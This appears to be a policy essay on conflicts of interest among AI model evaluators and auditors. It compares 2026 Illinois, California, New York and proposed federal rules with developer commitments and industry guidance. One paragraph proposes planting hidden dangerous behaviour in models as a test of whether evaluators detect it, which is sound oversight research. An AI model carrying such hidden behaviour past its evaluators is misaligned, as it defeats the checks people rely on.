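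Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, is a public ranking of AI models in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh and colleagues argued that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score. They counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and said it wasn't unfair for one developer to submit more versions than another.

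If a developer privately tests 27 equally good versions and only the best score is published, that score will be about 20 points too high on average, assuming chance typically moves a score about 10 points up or down (one standard deviation). This can happen even if nobody at the ranking organisation favours the developer. The remedy is to publish every score or limit the number of private tests. Having staff disclose their personal ties would not help. The paper therefore provides evidence about unequal access to a test, but little evidence about whether personal ties bias evaluators.

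Comparing existing reports by evaluators with and without ties to developers wouldn't settle that question either. Evaluators specialise in different risks, get different amounts of time and often test different versions of a model. If METR is more worried about a model than Accenture is, the cause could be Accenture's business interests, METR's assumptions about AI or differences in their tests.

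To separate these causes, researchers could train some models to have hidden dangerous behaviour, so that the right answers are known in advance, and assign the models at random to evaluators with and without ties. If evaluators without ties miss 20% of dangerous models and those with ties miss 50%, each group would need to test about 39 dangerous models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That is far more full-length evaluations than most evaluators could manage, but shorter tests might be practical.

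Evaluators could also adopt the repeat readings from Gujarat without waiting for an experiment. An organisation with no ties to the developer could rescore a random fifth of the ambiguous results in each evaluation without seeing the original scores. Over several evaluations, this would show whether evaluators with ties were consistently more lenient. Researchers could also check whether results cluster just below the level that would require a developer to delay a release, as the pollution readings did just below the legal limit.

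## What laws and company commitments require

Most of the rules described so far are voluntary, but in 2026 US states began writing similar ones into law. From 2028, Illinois will make the largest AI developers hire an independent auditor every year. From 2029, California will make many AI auditors register with the state and avoid certain conflicts of interest. Until then, American evaluators' duties to disclose their ties will come mainly from contracts, developers' promises and their own policies.

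### The main rules compared

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Its audit rule applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York already had safety laws for such companies, but only Illinois's law requires an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

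California enacted two laws about auditors on 9 September. AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits controls on an AI system that are needed to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to publish criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The law does not require developers to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

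The table compares these laws with a report on outside assessments from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, which is only guidance.

| Rule | Must the evaluator be independent? | What independence means | Ties to disclose, and to whom | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Yes, for the annual audit | Neither company has a financial interest in the other, and pay doesn't depend on results | Conflicts of everyone who works on the audit, in a report that the public can read with redactions | The developer hires an independent auditor and publishes the report; the auditor lists the conflicts |
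| California AB 1405 | Yes, for audits of compliance with state law | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgment | None among the required contents of the report | The auditor |
| California SB 813 | Yes, for recognition by the state | No operational or management dependence on the developer, and no pay that depends on results | How the auditor manages conflicts, to the agency; later changes in relevant funding, to the agency and the legislature | The auditor |
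| Frontier Model Forum report | Yes, as a recommendation | Independent judgment and, for some assessments, independent methods | None | Nobody has a binding duty |

If an auditor were close friends with one of the developer's engineers, Illinois would let the auditor work on the audit but require her firm to report the conflict. California might bar her from the audit, but if it didn't, her firm wouldn't have to tell readers about the friendship.

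### Illinois: a ban for firms and disclosure for their staff

Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits a developer from hiring an auditor if either company has a financial interest in the other. An audit firm that owned shares in OpenAI couldn't audit it, and OpenAI couldn't buy a stake in an audit firm and then hire it. The developer can pay for the audit, but whether it pays and how much may not depend on the result.

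The ban seems to cover the audit firm but not its individual staff. The evaluator whose husband works at OpenAI and will receive $600,000 of its shares could probably still be assigned to the audit, because her firm has no stake in OpenAI. However, the audit report must list everyone who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had, and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts, so readers would learn about her marriage. Arbitrators would treat a significant interest of this kind as a reason not to serve unless every party agreed.

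The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send one to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must also describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. Avoiding embarrassment isn't a permitted reason, so a developer would find it hard to justify deleting a sentence about an auditor's friendship with someone at the company.

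Privacy is also not a ground for withholding information from the report, unless another law protects it. Because the report names the auditors, a sentence such as "one auditor is married to an OpenAI employee" could identify a couple more easily than it would in an anonymous METR disclosure. But the Act doesn't require the report to name the spouse or friend, so the firm can leave that name out.

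The Act's list of definitions includes neither "financial interest" nor "conflict of interest". A firm that counts only money as a conflict could fail to report a friendship and believe it had complied. The National Academies committee's definition includes favours to friends, so the firm would have to report the friendship under that definition. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act, may have to settle the question.

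Developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the experiment there. Section 10(d) also sets no waiting period for auditors who used to work for the developer, and no limit on how long one person can lead its audit. In financial auditing, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act makes lead partners step aside after five years. But Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which might bring in stricter rules if the field agrees on some. The state also requires the lead auditor to sign the results, as Brundage and colleagues recommended.

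A developer that breaks the Act faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so fines alone may not persuade a developer to buy one. A developer might worry more about a public finding that it had hired an auditor with a conflict of interest.

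The Act doesn't require auditors to disclose their donors, but it will give the state some information about developers' owners. From January 2027, large privately held developers must file a list of everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did so in the previous five years. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 5% is about $48 billion. Someone who funded an evaluator and held a smaller stake wouldn't have to be listed. The 0.8% stake that Forbes linked to Dustin Moskovitz would be well below the threshold.

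### California: broader bans and less disclosure

Under AB 1405, an auditor must turn down an audit if any financial, business, employment or other interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count by itself. This rule is much broader than the Illinois ban and could cover friendships, consulting contracts and perhaps dependence on a donor.

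CalMatters' text of the law also contains three specific bans:

- An auditor can't assess its own work. If a firm helped Anthropic design a monitoring system, it couldn't later audit that system.
- An individual can't seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the developer while working on its audit.
- A firm can't assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer and had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit.

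An engineer who built OpenAI's safeguards and left the company six months ago couldn't audit them, but a salesperson who left on the same day probably could. The former employee in the earlier example, who left 18 months ago, probably could too. Brundage and colleagues also wanted a cooling-off period, but theirs would cover moves from auditor to developer as well as from developer to auditor.

An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after an audit. The final law lets an auditor start work there the day after the audit ends, as long as she didn't discuss the job during the audit. An auditor who hopes for an offer still has a reason to be lenient. In Bak-Coleman's example, a man's sister offers him a job at the company he is evaluating. He would break the specific rule only if he negotiated or accepted the offer. The offer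 might still count as an interest under the broader ban, but AB 1405 doesn't require the developer to report it.

The law has a separate test for licensed accountants, who count as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. This could matter if developers hire big accountancy firms such as Deloitte and PwC, which also have partnerships with Anthropic.

AB 1405 requires very little disclosure. The auditor gives the developer a report that must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, and include a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The report doesn't have to describe any ties to developers. Neither does the public register of auditors, which will list things such as a firm's certifications and methods.

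In *Halliburton v Chubb*, the UK Supreme Court set a lower threshold for disclosing a tie than for removing an arbitrator. AB 1405 has only the higher threshold, for removal. If an audit firm decides that a friendship wouldn't reasonably be expected to impair its employee's judgment, the employee stays on the audit and the firm doesn't have to tell anyone. Members of the public can report misconduct to the state, but they are unlikely to know about an undisclosed friendship. The firm's other employees might know, and the law forbids the firm to retaliate against them for reporting a violation.

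Auditors who want recognition under SB 813 will have to show the state how they manage conflicts. They must also report changes in their funding or governance that bear on their independence, starting no sooner than a year after the state recognises them. The legislature will see these reports, so a journalist may eventually learn that an auditor has a new donor. But someone who reads an audit alongside a developer's press release won't find this information in either. The state can suspend or drop an auditor over a conflict, but it hasn't yet written the procedures for doing so.

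Developers will have some influence over the criteria, because the working groups that advise the agency must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. These companies may object to rules that favour one of them, but they are less likely to object to rules that benefit them all.

If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider whether an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813, but the audit doesn't decide the case. An earlier version of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves, would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. Because a certificate would have helped developers so much in court, they would have had more reason to look for a lenient certifier than they do under the final version.

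### Most model tests are outside the audit rules

The Illinois audit checks whether a developer has complied with the Act's rules on safety planning and transparency, not whether a model can help someone make a weapon. SecureBio isn't carrying out this audit when it tests an OpenAI model before release, so the ban on financial interests and the duty to list conflicts don't apply.

A different part of the Act applies to such tests. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, including "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer could presumably comply by writing that two outside organisations tested the model for a week. The Act doesn't require the summary to mention that one of the testers had a close friend on the team that built the model.

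California's definition of an audit also seems to leave out most capability tests. Whether it covers a review like METR's assessment of Anthropic's risk report is less clear. State law already requires large developers to write a safety framework and comply with it, so a reviewer who checks whether Anthropic followed its framework may be conducting an audit under AB 1405, though one who only assesses whether the model is dangerous probably isn't. METR may do both in the same report, in which case it would need to know by 2029 which parts require registration.

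New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced the entire article containing the first version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Like Illinois, New York requires large developers to summarise how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It doesn't require the annual audit that would raise the question of an auditor's independence.

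The laws are strictest about annual compliance audits, but many of the ties that worry critics arise in short pre-release tests and embedded evaluations. AEF-1 and evaluators' own policies will still matter for these tests and embedded evaluations after 2029.

### The federal bill

Congress could replace this patchwork with a national rule. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Obernolte's office describes it as a risk-based national framework in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no later action in early September.

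The bill would require annual third-party audits, according to a summary in PRIA's *HR9925*. A federal official would license the auditors under rules on conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would monitor whether there were enough of them. Licensing would give the government more control over auditors than Illinois has, since it could presumably refuse a licence to a firm with serious conflicts before any developer hired it. Monitoring supply would also help answer the objection that strict rules would leave too few qualified people, since Congress could relax a rule or pay for training if auditors were scarce.

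Illinois has prepared for a federal law. Its agency can let developers comply with designated federal rules instead of the state's, only if the federal rules require independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. But the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, so developers can't be sure that the Illinois rules will survive until 2028.

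### What developers have promised

Developers' promises cover the embedded evaluators that state laws mostly leave out. After Amodei pledged in September to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, the company said these evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. California's SB 813 will apply a similar test, ruling out "operational or management dependence" on the developer.

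It's hard to say how much dependence is too much. METR might have to stop some of its research if it had to pay for the tokens AI companies give it for free, which looks like operational dependence if the term is read literally. Yet Anthropic has given METR more access than it has given its other evaluators. A sensible reading would exclude evaluators that couldn't survive without the developer and require the others to disclose what they receive and roughly what it is worth.

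OpenAI backed Amodei's idea and has also said that assessors should disclose conflicts, but its November agreements often let it approve each member of an assessor's team. To gain recognition under SB 813, an assessor must reach its conclusions free of the developer's control. A developer could get much the same result as dictating the conclusions if it rejected everyone likely to criticise it. An assessor with such a contract might need to show that OpenAI could refuse people only for stated reasons, such as security.

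These promises are also harder to enforce than a law. If Anthropic hired an evaluator who owned its shares, it would break its own conditions, but nobody could fine it for that alone. It would face more legal risk if it also told the public that the evaluator was independent. Illinois bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A false claim that an evaluator has no ties might violate this rule, since outside evaluation is part of how a developer manages risk. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest disagreement about whether a tie is a conflict probably wouldn't violate it.

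### Guidance from developers and governments

The Frontier Model Forum says its report describes its members' practices and does not set a standard. The report lists independent judgment among the characteristics of a good assessment, and says that assessors who confirm a developer's results should be independent of the people who developed the model. For open-ended assessments, it also values independent methods, where assessors choose their own tests.

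An evaluator who chooses her own tests may still be married to one of the developer's engineers. The report doesn't call for her to disclose the marriage. It even allows a developer's employees to carry out some open-ended assessments, if they are independent enough of the teams that normally test the model. These employees may well be able to challenge a colleague's method, but their salaries and shares still come from the company.

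The report is more demanding about security. It recommends that assessors sign confidentiality agreements, control access to sensitive information, and show that they can protect it before they receive it. Developers wrote the report, so it concentrates on the harm an outsider could do to a developer rather than the harm other people could suffer if an evaluator is too friendly to the developer.

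The best-practice document that governments wrote for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has no section on conflicts of interest. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software (often another AI model) grades the answers. It leaves out how to interpret the results, where an evaluator's friendship with someone at the developer could have a lot of influence.

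Some of its technical advice would still limit bias. It recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, record each change to their prompts and the reason for it, and compare automated scores with human judgments on a representative sample. An evaluator might improve her prompts five times when a model fails a harmless task, but give up after one attempt when it fails a dangerous one. A colleague who read her records could see the difference and ask about it, even if he didn't know she had a friend at the company.

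The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible. This helps in the same way, because another evaluator can repeat the test and check the result.

### Friendship, free access and consulting

The table shows how much the state laws would reveal about three common ties, assuming the evaluator is doing an audit the law covers.

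| Tie | Illinois Act | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor's close friend built the model | Public disclosure, if the friendship counts as a conflict | Possible ban, with no required disclosure | The firm must manage the conflict |
| The developer gives the firm free model access for its other research | Probably neither a ban nor disclosure | Possible ban, with no required disclosure | Possible bar to recognition; changes may appear in the annual report |
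| The firm has a separate consulting contract with the developer | Unclear | Probable ban if the contract is large, with no required disclosure | Possible bar to recognition; changes may appear in the annual report |

Illinois law deals best with the friendship because the report has to include the conflicts of everyone on the audit, whatever the auditor's role in building or testing the model's safeguards. In California, the firm would have to judge whether the friendship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's work. It probably would if she leads the audit and has known the engineer for fifteen years, but probably not if she maintains the software and sees him twice a year.

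The Illinois Act is harder to apply to free access because it benefits the whole firm. The Act requires developers to give auditors the access they need for the audit, but free tokens for the firm's unrelated research are more like a gift. Even so, they don't fit the usual meaning of a financial interest in a company, which is owning its shares or having lent it money. The duty to list conflicts covers the "personnel involved in the audit", and the tokens belong to their employer. A firm could therefore receive $400,000 of free credits a year without having to disclose them.

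A consulting contract could fall outside the Illinois rules in the same way. Suppose an audit firm earns $20 million a year by advising a developer on its sales, and none of the auditors works on that contract or earns a bonus from it. If "financial interest" means only shares and loans, the firm could do the audit, and its report would not have to list a conflict for any individual auditor. The report would describe the firm's procedures for managing conflicts, but it could omit the contract. The attorney general could prevent this by treating a large contract as a financial interest, or the legislature could require the report to disclose the firm's own conflicts.

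If Anthropic hired Accenture for a compliance audit, Accenture's other business with Anthropic would raise questions under both states' rules. In Illinois, the two companies' agreement to invest together in a centre inside Accenture might count as a financial interest, but the money Accenture earns by installing Claude for other businesses might not. In California, that money is clearly a business interest. Accenture could argue that using a separate team for the audit would keep this interest from affecting its judgment. But AB 1405 defines an auditor as a "person, partnership, or corporation", so the state could reply that the whole company has the interest.
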